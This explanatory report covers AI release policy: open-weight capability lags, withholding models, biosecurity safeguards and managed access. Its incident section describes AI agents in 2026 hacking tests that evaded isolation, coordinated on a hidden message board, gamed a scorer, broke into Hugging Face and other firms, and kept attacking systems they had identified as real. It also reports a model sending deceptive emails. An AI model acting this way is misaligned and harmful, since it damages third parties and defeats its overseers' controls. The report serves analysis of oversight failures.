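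AISI considers the seven-month estimate weaker evidence than the four-month one because it comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also suspects that it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

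The most recent estimate is from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. But if the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, closed models had reached its level by January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That could still be consistent with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 matched a later Mythos at finding flaws, because a combined score would also reflect its weakness at turning flaws into attacks.

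All these figures compare release dates, but attackers cannot always use a model as soon as it is released. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so most people who might download it could not run it. Other open models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

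### Refusals and lags together

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability in January and refuses 95% of requests to use it. If the lag is four to eight months, an open-weight model will have the same capability between May and September. If that model resembles GLM 5.2 or gpt-oss, it will refuse between a third and a half of such requests, until someone modifies it to stop refusing.

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open models are freely available. That is fair for capabilities the open models already have, but too pessimistic about newer ones. By September the closed model will probably have gained further abilities that no open model can match, and its safeguards can still restrict access to those. In effect, safeguards delay unrestricted access to each new capability by several months, and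 the developer has to safeguard each one in turn.

The example also combines refusal rates for biology with time lags for hacking and general ability, although AISI warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities. None of these estimates measures the lag in biology, which could be shorter. It could also be longer, particularly if developers of open models filter dangerous material out of their training data.

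### Whom withholding delays

Commey observes that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a substitute. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Volunteers who maintain free software may have none of these options, so withholding could delay defenders for longer than attackers.

Because substitutes turn up at a constant average rate in Commey's model, the wait for one follows an exponential curve. If the average wait is *m* months, the probability of having a substitute after *t* months is

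1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

where e is about 2.718. In a large group whose members search independently, this is also the share of the group that has one.

Suppose attackers wait 4 months on average for a substitute and defenders wait 12. After 6 months, 78% of attackers have one (1 − e^(−6/4)), but only 39% of defenders do (1 − e^(−6/12)).

| Months since the developer withheld the model | Attackers with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
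|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22% | 8% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 6 | 78% | 39% |
| 12 | 95% | 63% |
| 24 | over 99% | 86% |

If the developer had released the model at the start instead, everyone would have had it by month six, including the 22% of attackers and 61% of defenders who would not otherwise have had the capability by then. On these numbers, release gives more new capability to the defenders unless the model is more than about 2.7 times as useful for attack as for defence.

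The result depends heavily on who counts as an attacker. Commey separates sophisticated attackers from opportunists, who have neither the skill nor the money to find a substitute. If opportunists would wait ten years on average for a substitute, only 5% of them would have one after six months, so releasing the model then would give the capability to the other 95%. A developer has little reason to withhold a model if it mainly fears foreign intelligence services, which can soon find a substitute, but much stronger reason if it mainly fears amateurs.

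The defenders' average wait of 12 months is also questionable. An open-weight release such as GLM-5.3 reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, but the formula excludes such shared events. With a typical lag of four to eight months, a 12-month average makes sense only for defenders who cannot use the open model when it arrives, perhaps because they lack the hardware, the staff or their employer's permission. Some defenders are in that position, but others can use open models, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in with one from Z.ai.

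Commey's full model compares permanent restriction, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release of the weights with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal safeguards. It includes the wider benefits of access and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, defenders first in 31%, restriction in 18% and minimal safeguards in 7%. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything.

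Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Restriction was best in only 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what a release decision depends on than for making the decision.

### Giving defenders the model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer answer. In its model, a laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders can use a new AI model before attackers get it. Defenders and attackers then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each step has a weekly chance of success that rises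 with the quality of the AI model.

Giving both sides a better model does not help the defender much, because the defender has more steps to complete. By the paper's estimates, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview will usually ship first. When Landolt and colleagues upgraded both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender was hardly better off.

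In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best policy for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks. Compared with public release, this lowers attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as an example of this approach. When they randomly varied the estimated success rates, some period of early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials for each of the four model upgrades they examined.

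The length of the period is much less certain. It falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two. It also depends on the cost to the laboratory of each week of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume because they had no data. The weekly success rates came from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and estimated the rates from benchmark results. The random trials tested how much the length depends on disagreement among these five, but they could not correct an error that all five shared.

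The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With Commey's illustrative starting values, the best policy is also to give defenders access first. Landolt and colleagues can be more confident mainly because they assume that attackers get the new capability only when the laboratory releases it, whereas Commey assumes they could find a substitute at any time.

That assumption matters a great deal over 168 days. If attackers find a substitute after 4 months on average, only about a quarter of them would still lack one at the end, and the average head start would be about three months instead of five and a half. The capability lag raises the same doubt, because a 168-day period beginning in April 2026 would have ended in September or October, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August.

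Landolt and colleagues also treat the defenders as a single player that receives the model at once. In practice a laboratory gives access to only some defenders, and Commey's model includes the share of defenders the laboratory reaches and how fast they act. A selected defender benefits only if it puts its protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose again that attackers take 4 months on average, and that the laboratory gives selected defenders access 6 months before the public release. A defender that needs 2 months on average to deploy its fixes has a 66% chance of being in time, and one that needs 12 months has a 22% chance. Extending the period indefinitely would raise those chances only to 67% and 25%, so helping the slower defender work faster would achieve far more than giving it more time.

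The papers also differ on which mistake a laboratory is likely to make. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, delay costs the laboratory money, so it may release a model to everyone too early. Commey points out that restricted access can be profitable, because it protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent, so a laboratory may hold on to a model for too long. The more likely mistake probably depends on the business. A company that sells access to its own servers has a reason to restrict its models, while one that wins customers by publishing weights has a reason to release them quickly.

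Nobody has yet measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find a substitute for a withheld model, or how long defenders with access take to use it to protect users. Commey suggests that developers record who received a model early, when the resulting fixes reached users, and how often safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work. Such records would show how many of the flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos had been fixed on users' machines before GLM-5.3 appeared.

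## University groups and the case of biological models

A company can keep a model on its own servers and still sell access to it, but a university group gains almost nothing from a model that nobody else can use. Scientists build careers by publishing and by having others use their work, and most scientific journals and many funders require them to make data and software openly available. Rivera (2025) adds in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* that academics often value openness for its own sake. Open release is therefore the default, and a researcher who wants to withhold something has to argue for an exception.

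Bostrom and colleagues suggested following existing customs as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but this does little in a university because the custom there is to publish.

University teams are also small. For the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who build, fund or host biological AI tools. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, they concluded that even a simple system for registering users could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. The student who built a model may graduate a year after its release, leaving nobody to check who is using it. Most academic groups have no security staff and no expert on biological weapons to consult. Even the better-equipped organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed often judged risks case by case, with little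 guidance.

### What ethics boards and checklists cover

University ethics boards exist to protect research participants. Under US federal rules, the boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A group that trains a model on public protein sequences has no participants, so it may never need a board's approval.

Conferences go somewhat further. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and rejects papers without one before review. Authors must state whether they discuss their work's possible harms and whether they describe safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. But they may answer "no" if they give a reason. They do not have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, show that a safeguard works or delay a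 release.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, uses a similar checklist. Most of its questions cover what reviewers often ask about, such as experimental details and ethics-board approval. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several.

Authors also complete these checklists after they have trained the model, and sometimes after they have put it online. Many of the academic models that cause the most concern appear in biology journals, whose authors never see an AI conference's checklist.

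### Why biology is the best test

A *biological AI model* learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, rather than from ordinary text. Some of these models predict a protein's shape, and others design new proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. A model that predicts how a virus might escape the immune system can help people design a vaccine, but it could also help somebody make the virus more dangerous.

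Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to a survey by Epoch AI. They can do so because even the biggest training runs in biology use about a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier large language model run. Epoch AI considers data a tighter constraint than computing power. The amount of computing used in training is also a poor guide to what a model can do. RFdiffusion, an academic tool that designs new proteins, took about 1/640 of the computing that Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

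In biology, a dangerous capability is more likely than in hacking to appear first in a less careful setting, because a small group with unusual data could build something that no company has built.

The safeguards companies rely on also fit these models badly. A refusal test like BioTIER would make little sense for a protein model, which takes a sequence or structure and returns another, so there may be no question to refuse.

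### Counting safeguards

Villalobos and Atanasov published an early count of safeguards in biological AI models for Epoch AI in 2025. They collected more than 360 models, giving priority to recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards, and fewer than 3% of the models had any.

The newer dataset covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch AI searched academic databases and preprint servers and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. One language model discarded the irrelevant papers, and another extracted details of the models described in the rest, including any safeguards. Researchers then manually reviewed 72 "notable" models, chosen for reasons such as heavy citation, publication in *Nature* or *Science*, or a prominent developer.

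Only 3.2% of the 1,196 models had a documented safeguard, and most of the models that had one were general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the dataset includes because they can help with biology. Of these frontier language models, 95% had a documented safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17 of roughly 1,170. Of those 17, about 11 used safety techniques applied after the main training, about six filtered their training data, and only one filtered requests or outputs.

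The notable models did better, at 35%, but again mainly because of the frontier language models. Companies are also much more prominent among the notable models than in the dataset as a whole. Only 3% of all models came with a formal risk assessment or a test for dangerous capabilities.

Many biological models, such as those that predict whether a drug will stick to a protein, need no safeguard, so the 98.6% without a reported safeguard were not all built carelessly. The count of models with safeguards may also be too low. The researchers removed false reports by checking every model that the software listed as having a safeguard, but they did not recheck most of the others. The count would also miss any group that took precautions without writing about them. The 1.4% includes companies' biological models, so it is not a rate for universities alone.

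Documented safeguards are rare in both datasets. The two datasets do not show a trend, because the first concentrated on leading models and the second tried to cover the whole field.

Openness was much more common than caution. About 58% of the models came with the code needed to run them and 46% with their training data, while only 3.8% were available solely through a developer's servers. Developers released the weights of just 23%, but Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user who has a model's code and training data can train an equivalent one, given enough computing power. A university laboratory has enough computing power to do this for many small biological models.

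About one model in five builds on an existing model, most often the protein model ESM-2, the base for 58 others. What the developers of a few popular base models decide to leave out may therefore matter more than the habits of hundreds of smaller groups.

### Which tools could cause harm

Safeguards matter only for models that could do serious damage. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index to try to identify these models. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the index.

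The researchers divided biological tools into eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that they found 1,131 tools, while Chan and colleagues give the number as 1,107. The researchers selected 57 state-of-the-art tools, scored each for its misuse-relevant capabilities and for its maturity and availability, and combined the scores into one rating. They rated 13 tools red, which means they recommended action, and 15 amber, which means each needs a closer look. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

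Eight of the 13 tools rated most dangerous (61.5%) were fully open source. One more or one fewer would move the figure by almost eight percentage points. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the highest-rated tools had high misuse potential because of both their capabilities and their accessibility. Open tools were therefore more likely to be rated most dangerous, which would raise their share of that group.

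Chan and colleagues report another result that avoids this problem. The index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. If developers had routinely restricted their more dangerous tools, the more capable ones should have been harder to get. A sample of only 57 tools could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong habit of caution would probably have been visible.

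The 57 tools are also the most advanced ones, so they do not show that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. They come from developers of every kind in 24 countries, and the eight open red-rated tools may not all have come from universities. Outsiders cannot easily check because, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index does not name the tools it assessed. Publishing the names would have shown malicious users which tools to look for.

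RAND is building an observatory to keep the assessments up to date. It also plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from characteristics developers enter and suggest safeguards. A group without a biosecurity expert could use the calculator before deciding what to publish, although RAND does not intend the result as a certificate of safety.

### Leaving data out, and controlling who gets it

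Some developers have left dangerous data out of training although no rule required it. Researchers at the Arc Institute, a non-profit, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans from the training data for Evo 2. The training data for the original Evo excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale, a company, removed viral and other potentially worrying proteins from the training data for the open version of its model ESM3.

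Excluding the data does little harm if the model is for other purposes. Rivera reports that the exclusions did not noticeably harm the general performance of Evo or the open ESM3, although the open ESM3 became much worse at predicting the fitness of viruses, which a vaccine researcher might need. The protection is also weak once the weights are public, because anyone who has the missing data can train the model on it.

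An alternative is to control the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each step:

| Level | Kind of data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
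| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains |

The proposed controls include logs of who used the data, limits on downloads and monitoring for unusual behaviour. For the most sensitive data, scientists would work inside a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system where they bring their code to the data and can take out only checked results. Researchers in England already study health records this way. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside the system.

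Data controls appeal to universities because most of the work would fall on a few organisations that hold data, rather than on the many laboratories that train models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good control of the most dangerous data would make it safer to release models openly. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. A RAND report of August 2026 likewise recommended protecting biological datasets as well as tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

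The scheme would apply mainly to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It also assumes that, to learn the most dangerous skills, a model needs experimental data about what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if such models generalised well enough.

The restrictions would burden scientists. Rivera warns that wealthy laboratories could generate their own data or get privileged access, while poorer ones could not. Existing secure environments may also lack the computing power for a large training run. To avoid slowing the response to an epidemic, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a major outbreak.

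### Managed access and its price

Anthropic vets users before giving them Mythos, and developers of biological models could manage access in a similar way. Carter and Butchello propose four levels, with lighter checks for people who use a model on its host's servers than for those who download it:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
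| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from a wide range of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
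| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and from new experiments on their variants | The same users, if they have a specific project | The same users, if they have a reason |

An institutional email address may be enough at the lowest level that requires a check. To establish that someone has a reason for access, the host might hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications. For a specific project, it might ask for grant papers or contact a colleague. These checks are less demanding than those synthetic DNA companies make when a customer orders a dangerous sequence.

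The servers give the host a chance to notice signs of misuse, such as a sudden surge in requests or a design related to a dangerous pathogen. A hosted model can also be more accessible than an open one to scientists who lack the hardware or programming skill to run a model themselves.

Rivera objects that academic groups cannot afford any of this. They would have to rent servers, build the software that connects users to the model, and maintain it for years, probably without extra money or staff. They are also poorly equipped to judge which strangers to trust. One small foundation that Carter and Butchello studied spent significant time and legal fees just finding suitable terms for sharing its datasets.

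Restricting a model can also make it less useful to science. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code, and that other scientists might waste time rebuilding it. Google DeepMind has since let academics download the weights, a form of managed access. A US national laboratory that restricted a detailed epidemic model found few journals willing to publish its results.

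Rivera also doubted that current biological tools were dangerous enough to justify the expense, and complained that nobody had clearly defined the threats. RAND's index partly answers that complaint by setting out which capabilities matter and identifying 13 tools that have them to a worrying degree. It also suggests that not everyone would have to bear the expense. Under Carter and Butchello's scheme, a broad model like the one in the second row of the table would need only a brief check before download, and many tools would need none.

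The two sides are close on who should pay. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable access procedures. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk academic models if future tests show that the models need to be restricted. The national laboratories that Carter and Butchello interviewed were confident they had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures for such work.

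Shared hosting would still be expensive, and some scientists might not trust it. Foreign researchers could struggle to use a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said some scientists feared that revealing their interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Checks based on affiliation also favour famous institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the global South.

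Journals can make managed access easier by accepting papers whose riskier materials are restricted. *Science* published a study of how AI-designed proteins might evade the screening of DNA orders. Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation arranged tiered access to the riskier data and tools, so the researchers could publish without releasing everything.

### Review as a condition of funding

Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, applicants to participating grant programmes write a statement describing the risks their project could pose to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them, and the researchers receive the grant only after completing the review.

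This covers the harm to outsiders that ordinary ethics boards leave aside. It also happens before a group trains its model, when the group can still choose different data or budget for hosting. Carter and Butchello similarly advise developers of higher-risk tools to plan, before training a model, how they will share it.

The panel can judge only a plan, however, and the finished model may have abilities that nobody expected. The review also covers only the programmes that take part, while biological tools come from 76 countries. Funders with international reach could extend the idea. One such funder, which supports vaccine research, told Carter and Butchello that it planned to define expected behaviour for its partners and write requirements into their contracts. These could include responsible sharing of models and data. But a requirement that the funder does not pay for will create the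 same problem as a legal duty that a laboratory cannot afford.

### Why universities may not be the weakest point

Universities can rarely afford to train leading general-purpose models, so the differences among companies matter far more for hacking and other skills that emerge from very large models.

Academic openness also lets other people find faults. Chan and colleagues cite studies that found that sequences generated by Evo 2 failed to reproduce several features of natural genomes. Such results help correct exaggerated fears and hopes. An outside scientist would find it much harder to run the same checks on a model inside a drug company, and Epoch AI admits that it has little insight into such models.

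Some protein designers argue that a design is harmless until somebody makes it, and that finding one that works takes a great deal of laboratory testing. The evidence so far gives them some support. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed that it worked. A dangerous pathogen would need several traits at once, such as the ability to spread and to evade immunity. But Rivera expects better tools to reduce the testing needed, and thinks catching a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting until someone has built it.

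The skill needed to operate these tools has been another barrier, and AI agents may lower it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) pays particular attention to agents' use of design tools. Agents can plan a task and carry out many steps with other software. Zakaria also warns that connecting biological tools to general-purpose AI could make misuse easier. A company's agent might supply the expertise that a malicious user lacks, while an unguarded university tool supplies the design. The company could refuse the request or ban the user, but it could do neither if the agent were an open-weight model running on the user's own machine. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosting a tool behind basic user checks would make it harder for such agents to reach.

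## Where dangerous capabilities have surfaced: the record of releases and incidents

There is no confirmed case of a human pathogen designed entirely by AI, so evidence on whether careless groups are a danger has to come from text, images and hacking. In each of these fields, at least one developer has withheld a capability that another released.

### GPT-2 and Grok

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones over the following months. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November.

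The restraint lasted only about six months because OpenAI had described its method openly and two graduates with donated cloud computing could follow it. They did not think the model was dangerous, and they seem to have been right, since the feared harms had not appeared by November. Their success is a poor guide to 2026, though, because two graduates can no longer afford to copy a leading model.

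The harm from xAI's Grok was much more obvious. Around January 2026, people used it to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Apps for making fake nudes had already existed for years, and OpenAI and Google also had tools that could alter photographs convincingly. Both companies banned sexual images of real people and filtered requests for them, though users sometimes got past the filters. xAI was more permissive about sexual content, and Grok posted its pictures on the social network X, where the victim and everyone else could see them. xAI restricted the feature during January, after several governments complained.

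xAI's rivals already had the capability, so there is no delay to measure here. Grok differed from their tools in its safeguards and in how easily a user could publish the result. The rivals' filters did not protect the people whose photographs users put into Grok, so this is a clear case of one lax developer undoing the care of others. But xAI could tighten its controls within weeks because Grok ran on its own servers.

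### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because the model could turn software flaws into attacks and combine them into one that worked from start to finish. This ability concerned Anthropic's researchers more than the model's talent for finding complex flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A company has a commercial reason to call its own model alarmingly powerful, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at building them.

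SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating. Such access is less serious than theft of the weights, because a company can cut it off once it finds the users. Still, a group with worse intentions might have got in the same way.

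Rival models took longer to appear. In June Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2. CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to build attacks. It seemed to resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models did, though they apparently set a low standard. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant had already seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get round its restrictions. But GLM-5.2 did not match Mythos in capability. In July even the stronger Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading US models on NIST's test of building attacks.

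GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August, came much closer. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparisons of it with Mythos 5, a later model than the one Anthropic restricted in April. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* described later tests by Anthropic and Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for their developers.

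| Tester | What the test measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

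Oddly, GLM-5.3 looks better in Anthropic's result than in Z.ai's own. The two companies used different tasks, and when both models fail more than 85% of attempts, a test may be too hard to show a difference between them. Anthropic also has an interest in persuading people that open-weight models have become dangerous. Irregular's comparison is even less exact, because the two models were not tested on identical scenarios.

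The Straits Times also reports a NIST estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release. The estimate is more consistent with Z.ai's results for finding flaws than with its results for building attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

A November test supports the same conclusion. The Israeli company A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% and GLM-5.3 found 86%, and none of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did better than GLM-5.3. Each set of applications had 14 flaws, so the gap between 93% and 86% is a single flaw. The models differed more in cost. DeepSeek's model cost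 $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. However, A Security tested no Anthropic model, and finding planted flaws in web applications is very different from attacking well-defended software.

A capability that Anthropic guarded reappeared, at least in part, about four months later at a company that guarded it less. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. The resulting harm is much harder to assess. Forum posts suggest interest but don't establish that anyone carried out an attack. Nobody can monitor the people who downloaded the model, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that there were none.

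### Break-ins that began inside the laboratories

The most serious incidents of 2026 began at companies with elaborate safety policies and involved models that those companies were testing, so they don't fit the pattern.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including a research model that it never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tried to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents found ways around both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. This was the break-in that Hugging Face investigated with one of Z.ai's models.

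Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents were involved in an attempt to cheat on the test. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data, but the rest continued.

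OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

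The company also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The test itself made matters worse, because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Apparently the agents rarely gave up on a task, and they took more risks the longer they worked.

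OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems; three organisations were affected in total. The earliest case dated from April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that Claude published ran on 15 real systems.

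Anthropic's organisational failure was simpler than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open, so Claude treated real companies as part of the exercise. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor running the tests had checked the connection properly, and neither reviewed the records closely enough to notice. Two of the three victims had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

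Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's aims. That seems fair for much of what happened, but not all. Opus 4.7, one of the three models, identified its target as a real system in all four of its runs but did not stop. The newest of the three stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. This might be a sign of progress, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents.

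### One contractor, four companies

The contractor was Irregular, the firm that later tested GLM-5.3. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack. This appears to be a mistake, because The Record treats that attack as a separate case and OpenAI's account places it on OpenAI's own systems.

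Irregular had left test machines connected to the internet when they should have been offline. It had also given its fictional target company a name that matched a real company's web address. These were elementary errors, and four of the richest companies in the industry failed to catch them. Matthew Mittelsteadt, one of the experts Semafor interviewed, described keeping a test offline as a matter of "basic control measures".

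The formula for unequal groups gives a lower chance of trouble when mistakes are shared, but this case suggests a drawback. Because the companies shared a tester, Irregular, one error exposed at least three of them to the same kind of accident in a few months. If each had used a different tester, the error would have affected only one company. Sharing a tester also meant that one repair protected all the clients at once, when Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests.

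Government testers face similar problems. According to The Record, Britain's AISI reported that Mythos 5 had created fake online personas, put malicious code into a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers during a test. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that dangerous capabilities appear *first* in careless groups. Breaking into Hugging Face required an exceptionally skilled and persistent model, which came from a company with a detailed safety policy. Accidents during hacking tests can also happen only at groups that run such tests.

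The evidence better supports the claim that danger appears in careless settings, including those inside careful companies. Testers switch off the safeguards that protect the public so that they can measure what a model can do. The models in the Anthropic incidents ran without the usual filters and monitoring, and OpenAI told the public that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards, as reported by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that accompany ChatGPT. The company designed and ran that comparison itself. Even if the true reduction is much smaller, a company's public product may be a poor guide to how safely the same model behaves in its laboratory.

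### What a quiet record can mean

Hardly any of these incidents became public simply because a company found one and announced it.

| Company | Break-ins | When the company knew | When it told the public | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
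| Meta | Not stated | After a warning from Irregular | Early August | The Information reported it that day |
| Google | May | End of July | September | The Wall Street Journal reported it |

Anthropic came closest to disclosing incidents voluntarily. It looked for incidents that nobody outside the company had noticed and published what it found within a week, but it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, after a researcher who had raised safety concerns resigned.

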